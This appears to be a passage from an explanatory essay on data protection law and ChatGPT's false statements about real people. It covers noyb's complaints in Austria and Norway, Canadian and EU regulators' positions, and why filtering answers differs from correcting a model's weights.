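Noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, has tested this twice against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure, who had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date of birth for him. Fortune (2024) reported that the man was Max Schrems, noyb's founder, and that OpenAI had told him it was impossible to stop the error. In the complaint, noyb also accused OpenAI of not disclosing which data had led to the false date. OpenAI replied to the man's request for his data that June, but the reply was apparently still incomplete, according to noyb's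 case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed in Norway on 20 March, concerns a far more damaging error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, and it described him as a convicted criminal who had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. The answer mixed this invention with true details of his life. Noyb wants the regulator to fine OpenAI and to order it to delete the output and fine-tune the model "to eliminate inaccurate results", according to TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint*.

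As of the latest entries on noyb's site, neither complaint had led to a published decision. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is handling both because OpenAI has its main European establishment in Ireland. In December 2025, noyb listed the Austrian complaint as pending, with no new step since January 2025. In November 2026, it listed the Norwegian complaint as pending, last updated in June 2025.

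OpenAI could argue that an invented statement isn't personal data. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, suggests that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. On that view, a user who asks for a crime story about her neighbour gets fiction, while Hjalmar Holmen got something that looked like a factual answer. The distinction is sensible, and a right to correct false data would make little sense if data stopped being personal whenever it was false.

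In May 2026, four Canadian privacy commissioners published a joint report on ChatGPT. They found problems with OpenAI's measures for keeping personal information accurate and with people's ability to correct it, according to the Commission d'accès à l'information's *Résultats de l'enquête conjointe sur OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI agreed to explain more clearly, within six months, how users can challenge the accuracy of an answer, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. A clearer explanation may help people request corrections, but it doesn't guarantee that OpenAI can make them.

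During the investigation OpenAI also retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ChatGPT's main models when Schrems complained, so the model that got his birthday wrong is probably no longer in use. A regulator that takes two years to decide would have to write an order that also covers the replacement models.

EU institutions follow a separate regulation with similar rights. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees them, issued guidance on generative AI in June 2024 and revised it in October 2025. The guidance advises institutions to check the accuracy of both outputs and training data, and to get contractual assurances and documentation about the accuracy of data from outside providers. It also advises them to reconsider using a system if they can't maintain accuracy. This test is more demanding than the one for default in M-26-04, because a vendor can cooperate and still fail it. The guidance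 also recommends traceable records of how a system uses personal data, because an institution has to find the data before it can correct it.

### Why blocking an answer does not correct the model

According to noyb's Austrian complaint, OpenAI said it could block answers about Schrems only by blocking all information about him. Such a filter checks the request or the answer for a name and blocks any match. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model is just as likely to produce the false date whenever the filter doesn't apply.

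Suppose that, without a filter, a model falsely accuses a man in 30% of answers to questions that name him and 10% of answers to questions that describe him by his job and town. If four in five questions use his name, 26% of all answers contain the accusation. A filter that blocks every answer to questions that name him cuts this to 2%. This protects him well and quickly, but users who describe him still get the accusation as often as before. The filter also blocks true answers to questions that name him, and may block answers about other people with the same name.

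After OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT, the chatbot stopped identifying Hjalmar Holmen as a murderer, though noyb maintains that the false information remains in the system. OpenAI probably has no stored record of the story to delete, because hallucinations are, as Jansen explains, new content rather than copies of errors in the training data. But the model's weights may still lead it to produce a similar story when search is off or finds nothing about him. OpenAI could test this by turning search off and asking about him several hundred times, with varied wording.

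Regulators disagree about whether a language model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that they don't, so a person's rights apply to the system's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was more cautious that December, saying regulators must decide case by case. A reliable filter might be enough to comply if Hamburg is right, but the developer may have to change the weights if they do contain personal data.

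Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but no current method can meet noyb's demand to "eliminate" inaccurate results. Training a model on the facts about one man could alter its answers about other people, and the error might return in a later version. A regulator could instead order OpenAI to keep the rate at which its model makes the false accusation below a stated limit, with and without search, and to test the current model and each new one against that limit.

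If an agency's assistant makes a false claim about a resident, the agency should also search its files for copies of the claim and correct them. A filter on new answers does not change text that a caseworker has already pasted into a record.
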